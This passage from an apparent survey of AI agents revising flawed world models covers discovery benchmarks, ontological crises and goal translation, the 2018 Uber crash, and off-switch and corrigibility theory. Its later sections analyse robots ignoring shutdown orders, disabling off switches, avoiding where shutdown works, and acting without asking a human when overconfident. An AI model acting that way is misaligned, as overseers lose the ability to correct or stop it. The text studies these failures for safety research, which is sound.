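In another experiment, Yang and colleagues told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each room. This should have helped a lot if Astra's main problem was noticing, but its discovery rate rose only to 28.6%. The percentages fit 42 runs in each condition, which would mean an increase from 7 discoveries to 12, small enough to be chance. Even with the clue, Astra failed in more than 70% of its runs, so much of the difficulty comes after noticing. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help either, because Astra still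 stopped after about 40.

An agent can also suspect its model too readily. The fifteenth room obeyed ordinary physics, and the judge rejected 36% of the reports about it, either for claiming an anomaly that did not exist or for explaining ordinary motion without good evidence. For instance, DeepSeek-Flash gave a ball equal pushes on and off a grey tile, found that it rolled farther on the tile, and concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. The judge rejected none of Astra's reports on this room.

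### Mistaking a new problem for a familiar one

An agent may choose the wrong kind of model at the outset because the problem looks like one it knows. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* by changing a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days, and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the changed version, he leaves on Monday, and the solver only has to count the days.

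Nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%). About 91% of the language models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

Memory seems to be part of the reason. The researchers gave each language model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to reproduce the rest word for word. The better it did this, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

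However, the language models answered without extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, while the people had no time limit. The study is therefore better evidence of how language models answer right away than of what an agent does when it has time to reason. Even under these conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal reading when the trick was removed.

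Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) did allow extended reasoning in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*. They used 100 multiple-choice medical questions in which a familiar cue points to a wrong answer. In one, a patient on blood thinners has become less alert, which would normally call for a brain scan to check for bleeding. But this patient has anencephaly, taken in the question to mean having no brain, so bleeding there is impossible. The right answer is to gather more information.

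The best language model, Claude 4.1 Opus, answered 75% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant. Language models without extended reasoning did much worse. The five best language models reliably gave correct answers to 55% to 70% of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. That comparison favours the language models because the researchers selected those questions for the physicians' mistakes.

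The two studies are compatible if extended reasoning lets a language model override a familiar pattern. But neither tests whether a language model can think of a new kind of explanation, which an agent also needs to do, because the medical questions list the right answer among the options and the altered riddles need only an ordinary reading.

Agents made similar mistakes over longer periods in the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays by the two language models, which both scored below 1%. The models often mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from the wrong game. In one run, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The win made it more confident in a version of this theory, and it never recovered on the second level,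 which depended on the real rule. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it kept returning to comparisons with other games instead of making a plan.

### What has changed with newer language models

GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 had all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 by November 2026, according to ARC Prize. Some of the earlier failures came from how the test was set up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes an improvement in July that came from changing the set-up. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% in the standard set-up to 99.9% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. An agent that loses its reasoning after each move will find it harder to notice that its predictions are failing.

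Astra also extended its models as it played. In a maze game where it could run code, it began with a program for navigation, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

ARC Prize cautions that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Players also learn when they have completed a level, whereas agents in Yang and colleagues' rooms got no signal that their law was incomplete. This may be one reason Astra could finish almost every game but discovered so few hidden laws.

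The newest language models still show weaknesses in more open-ended work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six language models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, they relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with these habits is less likely to look for a rival formal model, and might not recognise a better one if offered it. This evidence is indirect because Epoch graded the quality of the work and did not set out to measure how agents revise their formal models.

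Epoch has also tested whether agents can come up with a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a technique for training AI that would match a recent human invention they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test compared agents with a single, fairly demanding technique, but it suggests that imagination can still limit an agent that can run plenty of experiments.

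### Do written records of hypotheses help?

If agents lose track of evidence, one remedy is to make them record each hypothesis with the results for and against it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents a system for this called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2.

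An agent using GPT-5.5 investigated which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favours, and why. In one task, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, and the evidence lowered this to 0.14. It then tried a refined explanation, whose probability fell from 0.58 to 0.18. These failures led the agent to search in a different direction, which contributed to its final rule.

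On one of the tasks, Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that made and revised plans but had no such record, running each three times. Of the steps they counted, the planning agent spent 83% on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. The design partly explains this, since only the other agent had a place to record its beliefs. The comparison also measures how the agents worked, not whether their conclusions were right.

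No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned in the three tasks. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested its favourites severely enough. The second possibility is a concern because hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at an average of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. An agent that starts out confident in the wrong kind of model may therefore stay confident even if it keeps a record.

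Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, measured whether keeping a record leads to better answers. Their system, EpiCompass, checks every hypothesis against all the experiments so far and keeps a list of what remains unexplained. The agent drafts four candidates for each hypothesis it proposes, and reviews the whole record before submitting an answer. On a benchmark of altered physical laws, EpiCompass raised accuracy from 47% to 61% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 38% to 53% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

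The share of Flash-Lite runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. The share in which it searched too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. A record therefore seems to help an agent act on conflicting evidence more than it helps the agent think of an alternative.

Better predictions did not always bring better explanations. In Wiemann and colleagues' worlds, EpiCompass reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error tenfold, but the model's average explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. Yu and colleagues tested only fairly small or inexpensive language models, and stronger ones may gain less from a record if they already keep good notes.

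These gains do not necessarily conflict with the results of Ríos-García and colleagues, who conclude that better software around a language model cannot repair its reasoning. In their analysis, the choice of software accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. But they compared only two simple ways of letting a language model use tools, and neither kept an explicit record of hypotheses.

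A record also makes possible a safeguard that does not rely on the agent's judgement. A separate program could compare the agent's recorded predictions with the results and stop the agent when they repeatedly disagree, as they did when GPT-5.5's fits got stuck four times in a row. This would prevent the agent from ignoring a misfit, but the program could not supply the missing idea, and it would have only the data that the agent had chosen to collect.

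## What happens to an agent's goals when its ontology changes?

When an agent replaces a wrong model with a better one, its goal may be stated in terms that the new model's ontology doesn't contain. Suppose a programmer who knows only classical physics builds an agent to keep a room at 20 degrees, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent later adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It predicts more accurately, but it can no longer work out how good any outcome is. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this problem an *ontological crisis*.

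A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of observations, which stay the same whatever model explains them. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc objects that designers care about changes in the world, that any signal is only a proxy for these, and that the agent may try to manipulate the signal. He wants to define the goal in terms of the world and translate it whenever the agent's model changes.

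### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the model from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. When the agent changes models, its possible actions and observations stay the same and only the states differ.

The goal is a utility function *U*, which gives a value to each old state. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so one new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The value of a new state *s* is then the average value of the old states *o* it maps to:

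*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*(*o*)

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. With both maps, each model can imitate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for example, the agent can translate the current state into old states, apply the action in the old model, and translate the result back. De Blanc picks the two maps that make these roundabout predictions as close as possible to the direct ones. If *T*₀ˣ and *T*₁ˣ are the old and new models' tables of what action *x* does, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ their tables of what the agent observes in each state, he minimises

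Σₓ [KL(*T*₁ˣ, ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + KL(*T*₀ˣ, φ*T*₁ˣψ)] + KL(*A*₁, *A*₀φ) + KL(*A*₀, *A*₁ψ)

His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for the maps by making small improvements from random starting points, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

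| Old cell | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old cells had utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new cells have utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still heads for the right end. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, which also seems sensible.

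The old model can only roughly imitate the new one. An agent that steps right from the middle of the five cells always reaches cell 4, but the prediction made by way of the old model gives cell 4 a probability of 0.36 and the right end 0.5. The search found several different maps that no small change could improve. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

### Maps that lose the goal

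De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled the states, so more than one map may be best. Suppose a customs agent holds one of two crates that look identical, one of medicine and one of fake pills. It can keep its crate or exchange it for the other, and its goal is to hold the medicine. A new model describes the crates by chemistry, so its two states are holding the crate with the active molecule and holding the one without it. Matching medicine to the molecule gives a perfect score, but so does matching medicine to the *absence* of the molecule, because in either state keeping the crate changes nothing, exchanging it leads to the other state, and the agent observes the same thing. An agent that used the second map would try to hold the fakes.

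A unique map can also preserve the wrong goal. Suppose the corridor's designer wanted the agent at the right end because a charger was in the fourth cell. The map sends the agent to the fifth cell, but the charger is still in the fourth. De Blanc mentions standing one step from the end as a possible but less plausible answer. Neither model contains the charger, so comparing them can't show which cell the designer had in mind.

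As with reverse Bayesianism, the result depends on which features of the old model the method preserves. De Blanc's criterion matches states that play similar roles in prediction, but two such states can still differ in ways that matter to the designer.

### An agent that never leaves its ontology

One objection to de Blanc's account is that many agents would never face such a crisis. Suppose a designer writes an agent's prior and utility function in the same ontology. Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the models the agent already has, all of which use that ontology. If those models are too limited to describe what the agent sees, it becomes confused. If they are rich enough, it describes the new facts in terms of the old ontology. Either way, its utility function still applies, although it may no longer pick out what the designer wanted.

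Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Yudkowsky's website about AI alignment, gives an example of how badly this could go. An agent with unlimited computing power has the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even though this goal seems clear, the designers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, and if they do, they may still not know how to find diamonds inside the agent's model.

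AIXI has the second difficulty because its models are arbitrary programs that predict what its webcam will show. One of them might contain a detailed simulation of the world, but no general rule can locate the diamonds in it. *Ontology identification problem* therefore considers a variant of AIXI whose models are all universes made of classical atoms, so that a programmer can write a rule for counting diamonds in any of them.

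This agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and some electrons, and carry on making diamonds. The agent can't reach that conclusion, because all its models describe universes made of basic atoms. The simplest model that fits the evidence describes a universe containing an enormous computer, built from atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer, and it's hard to guess what it would do to our universe.

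The agent may predict its webcam very well throughout, but it behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quantum physics and doesn't care what happens in a quantum universe. In an expected-utility calculation, giving those universes zero probability has the same effect as giving every outcome in them the same value. The objection is correct that this agent avoids a crisis, but the designer gets no more diamonds as a result. The universal prior's guarantee covers only the loss from predicting observations, so an agent can satisfy it with models in which the terms of its goal refer to nothing the designer cares about.

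Yudkowsky called the common-sense response *utility rebinding* and knew of no formula for it. The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but it may no longer be able to find them if its definition of a programmer also mentions carbon atoms. He also expected the problem to arise long before an agent discovers new physics, because an agent also has to translate its goal when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

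### The carbon-13 diamond

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks no formula could do this job, and his argument uses an even smaller change. An agent has learned from examples to make diamonds, and all the carbon in those examples was carbon-12. Diamonds made of carbon-12 were labeled good, while other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements were labeled bad. The agent then comes across carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron, and has to decide whether a carbon-13 diamond counts as a diamond.

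The agent could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12 or like another element, and both choices fit every example it has seen. Armstrong concludes that preferences about the contents of one model do not determine preferences about the contents of another, and that any method that gives an answer adds an assumption. De Blanc's map would probably match carbon-13 to carbon-12 because the two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the assumption it adds is that chemical behaviour is what matters.

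How much the answer matters depends on the situation. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13. Suppose the strict reading counts only carbon-12 atoms bonded to four other carbon-12 atoms. In an ordinary diamond, about 95% of the atoms still qualify (0.989⁵), so the agent can make ordinary diamonds without settling the question. If somebody offers it a warehouse of pure carbon-13, the two readings give opposite answers about everything inside. An agent with a supply of both kinds of carbon could start with the carbon-12, which counts on either reading. It would then be treating translations of its goal like a set of models and acting on what holds across all of them.

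Armstrong's example is hard partly because it is so simple, and he thinks such toy cases mislead people about where the difficulty lies. A more realistic agent has other purposes and preferences to guide it. If it makes diamonds for wedding rings, it can check whether carbon-13 diamonds serve that purpose. If it also values beauty, carbon-13 should be as good as carbon-12, though an agent that values purity might prefer carbon-12. Its designers may also have given it preferences about how to extend its preferences. Armstrong therefore recommends deciding how an agent *should* extend its goals and building that into the agent.

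People seem to rely on surrounding goals in this way. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, and then loses her faith. She may still want to help them, and justify it by common decency instead. An agent whose only reason for helping the poor was a line in its old model would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

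But surrounding goals sometimes conflict. Yudkowsky compares the question of unusual carbon atoms to the question of whether chimpanzees are people in the sense that matters morally. Once we describe minds by their parts, chimpanzees turn out to have some of the parts that people have and lack others, such as the ability to use recursive language. A new definition of "person" in terms of those parts will either include chimpanzees or exclude them, even if whoever wrote it never thought about them.

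### Concepts that carry over

Some concepts may survive a change of model without anyone having to decide how to extend them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee this. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain the observations using different hidden variables, or *latents*. Alice and Bob could be the same agent before and after it changes models.

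They call a latent Λ *natural* if it satisfies two conditions.

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. That is, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ), so Λ explains everything the two observations have in common.
- *Redundancy*: either observation is enough to work out Λ. That is, Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions. Measuring any moderately large portion of the gas gives the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed motions in one portion provide almost no information about those in a distant portion.

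Suppose both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Alice can calculate her latent from *X*₁ or from *X*₂, and the two results always agree. But *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Bob's latent is known, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Bob's latent therefore fixes Alice's. For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent is a function of Bob's whichever mediating latent he uses. Bob can use *X*₁ itself, which trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice must be able to calculate her latent from *X*₁ alone. The same argument applies to *X*₂.

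This could help the agent with the thermostat. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about portions of the air, and explains what they have in common, then temperature must be a function of the model's variables. The agent would then know that such a function exists, though it would still have to find it.

In the patrol example, suppose one of two gangs is at work, with equal probability. One gang lands at the north dock on 90% of nights, and the other lands at the south dock on 90%. Two clerks each record ten nights, with no nights in common. Given the gang, the nights are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy nearly holds, because either record alone points to the right gang in all but about 1 case in 600. On average, a record leaves 0.003 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

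When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem still guarantees that the uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Suppose a new analyst describes smugglers by their home ports and debts, and has no term for gangs. If her variables explain everything the two records have in common, they must determine the gang to within about 0.005 bits, so a patrol whose goal was to catch the northern gang can keep that goal.

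Suppose instead that one gang lands north on 60% of nights and the other on 40%. A ten-night record now leaves about 0.75 bits of uncertainty, so the limit is 1.5 bits. A limit that high guarantees nothing about a 1-bit question, and the new variables might not distinguish the gangs at all. Longer records would restore the guarantee.

An old concept can also survive as a coarse version of a new one. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. The two results match unless the bias is very close to one half, and the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then implies that knowing the exact bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result. An agent with a goal about coins that mostly land heads could therefore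 carry that goal into an ontology of exact biases.

### What approximation costs

Exact natural latents almost never exist. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) considers two people who each see a copy of the same random bit. If the copies are perfect, the bit is an exact natural latent. If there is a 1% chance that somebody has replaced one copy with a fresh random bit, the copies still share 0.955 bits of information, but the two people can no longer each calculate something informative from their own copy and be certain that their results match.

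*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how close to natural a latent can be. A natural latent explains everything two views of the world have in common, and can be learned completely from either view alone. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the same biased die. The bias explains what their runs have in common, but Alice can't learn it exactly from her rolls. Adding Bob's rolls would double her data and halve the variance of her estimate, which would give her half a bit more information about the bias, however long the runs are. A latent that leaves a little unexplained can come closer to natural. But when the two views are normally distributed and almost identical, every latent either leaves at least about a fifth of a bit unexplained or has at least that much that can't be learned from one view alone.

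These drawbacks may matter little in practice, because few goals depend on such small differences in accuracy. After a million rolls, Alice knows the chance of each face to within about a thousandth, and Bob's half a bit would shrink her margin of error by only 30%.

The requirement that the two agents make the same predictions is harder to meet. An agent usually changes models because the old one predicted something wrongly, so its old and new models must disagree somewhere. The theorem still applies to concepts that depend only on observations the old model predicted correctly. It doesn't extend to models that agree only approximately, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

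In their counterexample, somebody sends a million random bits through a channel. One agent is almost certain that the channel copies the bits perfectly, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and the second agent's is empty. Fifty bits is a realistic amount of evidence, since 58 readings from the alternating device provide that much for model C over model A. A reader of the post replied that this sensitivity may be appropriate, because a single clever experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a system.

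### Which human concepts might fail

*A Test Suite for Concepts* notes that the work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, dogs and biased coins as examples, and very rarely discusses friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Designers would most want an agent to preserve concepts like these last four, but there are reasons to expect some of them to fail the conditions for natural latents.

Redundancy fails when a fact can be learned only from several observations taken together. A reader of a companion post, also called *Natural Latents*, asked how the theory deals with such cases. For example, a record of what someone said and a record of what they later did may each reveal nothing about whether they kept a promise, even though the two together are enough to tell. Two witnesses who each saw everything would satisfy redundancy, so whether a concept is natural depends on how one divides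 the observations.

Other concepts depend on a point of view. A plant is a weed only if a gardener doesn't want it there. Pärnpuu mentions that pointing a finger is harmless in some cultures and very insulting in others. A model could predict every movement of the finger without representing the insult. People also care about things that no available observation reveals, as with the two crates, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

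Wentworth and Lorell have some evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have likely meanings in mind, and neural networks appear to represent many concepts that people recognise. But *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that current AI systems converge because they all learn from the human-scale world, as human instruments and theories record it. If so, the convergence may not last when an agent starts building models from its own experiments.

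### When the better predictor is worse to act on

An agent can therefore have a reason to reject a model that predicts better, if that model leaves out what the agent's goal is about. Suppose a smuggling boat and a fishing boat land every night, one at each of two docks. The patrol's old model contains only smugglers, who land at the north dock 70% of the time, so the patrol goes north and catches seven in ten of them. A new model uses radar to predict the arrival of every boat to the minute. Its ontology has boats, speeds and courses, but no smugglers. It correctly predicts one boat at each dock every night, so it gives the patrol no reason to prefer either dock. If the patrol relied on this model alone and chose at random, it would catch only five in ten smugglers.

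The radar data would favour the new model by an enormous Bayes factor, and the model would pass every predictive check, because none of these tests involves the goal. An agent choosing between models therefore also needs to know whether it can calculate the terms of its goal from each model's variables, and how accurately. (The goal may have been badly stated to begin with, as when a reward model omits something people value, but that is a separate problem.)

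The patrol can keep the radar and use the old model until it has a rule for recognising smugglers in the new one. Suppose records of past arrests show that smugglers approach on an unusual course. If this picks out the right boat on nine nights in ten, the patrol can use the new model to catch nine smugglers in ten. An agent that uses a language model to write its formal models needs a rule like this for each one. A designer could require the agent to state the rule, and then test the rule on boats whose cargo is already known.

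## How confident reasoning in a wrong model causes harm

Every model leaves something out, and the omission often does little harm. It becomes dangerous when an agent treats what its model omits as impossible and takes no precautions against it. In one well-documented case, this contributed to a death. The evidence for other ways a wrong model can cause harm comes mostly from theorems and small worked games, which show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

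### A pedestrian crossing where the model expected none

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the software classified her.

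The software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along a traffic lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and predicted that they would stay where they were.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
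| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

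The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but two features of the design kept the software from using what they recorded. First, it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it tracked her as a series of new objects rather than one object moving steadily sideways toward the car's path. Second, it never gave a pedestrian the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

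The class "other" let the designers represent ignorance about what an object was, but they had the model assume that objects in this class don't move, so the class offered little protection.

These errors used up the time available for braking. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the car could brake, it needed roughly 40 metres to stop. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres away when the software first predicted a collision. The software then delayed braking for a second, which Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard if that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

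The model contributed to the crash, but the NTSB judged the probable cause to be the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a video on her phone, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber also kept Volvo's own emergency braking disabled while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

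Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for jaywalking. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. These changes required no new discovery, because Uber's staff already used the category that was missing from the model. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks and had been trained for it.

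### Why uncertainty about people's wishes makes an agent defer

People who can overrule an agent can catch some errors that it can't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent has a reason to let people overrule it. In its model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, *U*, is uncertain. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0, and the robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human.

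A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as large as both 0 and the average of *U*. The robot strictly prefers to wait if it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, even if it is nearly sure that the action is good.

Suppose the patrol agent is considering searching every boat in the harbour. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the harbour master would welcome the search, making it worth 10, and a 20% chance that she would object to the delays, making it worth −20. Searching at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for her answer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she will stop the search if she objects.

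If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *q*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*q*, so the agent should still wait as long as she errs less than a third of the time. By contrast, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that is certain of *U* defers only to a perfectly rational human. Not deferring is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

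But an agent can also be confident because its model is wrong. Suppose the harbour master gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, and the patrol agent puts the chance that she objects at 0.1% when the correct figure is 20%.

| | Search at once | Wait for her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value according to the agent's model | 9.97 | 9.89 |
| Value with the correct probabilities | 4 | 7.88 |

The agent searches without asking the harbour master because, in its model, she is more likely to spoil a good plan than to stop a bad one. It respects her wishes, and its calculation is correct within that model.

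A correct model of preferences may not be enough either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if the human and the agent each see only part of the situation, the agent may have reason to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational.

### When the model of preferences is wrong

An agent usually has to infer people's preferences from their behavior. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that learns from a person's orders. Each action has several numerical features for things the person might care about, and the robot estimates how much weight she gives each one. She sometimes orders an action that isn't the best for her.

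A robot whose model of a person's preferences includes the right features eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to disregard her mistaken orders. A robot whose model lacks some of those features disobeys too often and can do worse than an obedient one. If the person gives an order because of something the model omits, the robot cannot represent her reason and may treat the order as a mistake. Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient, and it still learns to do better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

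They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence about the person's preferences. If its model has the right features, it nearly always would, because almost any order is the best choice under some weighting of those features. If the robot would often have chosen differently, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

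*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that passes this kind of test and still fails. The robot represents two actions, one good and one bad, as a single action. It observes the person choosing that action every time and predicts her perfectly. When the robot is free to act, it performs the bad version every time. If the good version is shutting down, the robot ignores every order to shut down but still predicts every order correctly. The test compares orders with predictions only after the robot has described both in its own terms, so the test can't detect a distinction that those terms leave out.

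Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances, and the person knows which. In 10% of robots, a programmer has written a minus sign as a plus, so the −50 becomes 54. A faulty robot expects the risky action to bring 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing it learns from the person's orders can change its choice. If it can decide whether to obey an order to shut down, it ignores that order too.

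In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and faces the −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is at best 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, whatever orders the person gives. She would be better off without the robot. If the programmers had hard-coded it to obey shutdown orders, she could get 1 from each working robot and shut down the faulty ones, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if a faulty robot can avoid the place where the shutdown order works, because its model gives it a reason to.

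The earlier theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about *U* are correct. Carey's robot is uncertain about what the person wants, but it treats the formula that translates her wishes into rewards as certain.

Later proposals try to make an agent accept correction under weaker assumptions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires an agent that already tries to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to ensure. It offers a method that can start from any goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the bound on violations of the shutdown requirements grows in proportion to the error in the agent's learned objectives, so it is less reassuring for an error large enough to turn −50 into 54. All these results concern idealised agents. They identify a danger for designers to check for, but don't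 show that any deployed system has resisted shutdown for this reason.

### Plans that exploit a model's errors

An agent compares many plans and picks the one its model rates highest. If the ratings contain errors, it tends to pick a plan that the model overrates. Suppose every plan is really worth nothing, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 plans will appear to be worth about 2.5 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. So the more plans the agent compares, the further its chosen plan tends to fall short of its rating. This partly explains why Markowitz's method does badly with short records, since it puts too much money into shares whose past returns happened to be high.

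*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies a related failure, in which a model ranks two policies in the wrong order. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that policy π would earn on average in the real environment, and *J*′(π) the total that the agent's world model predicts. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

*J*(π) > *J*(π′) and *J*′(π′) > *J*′(π)

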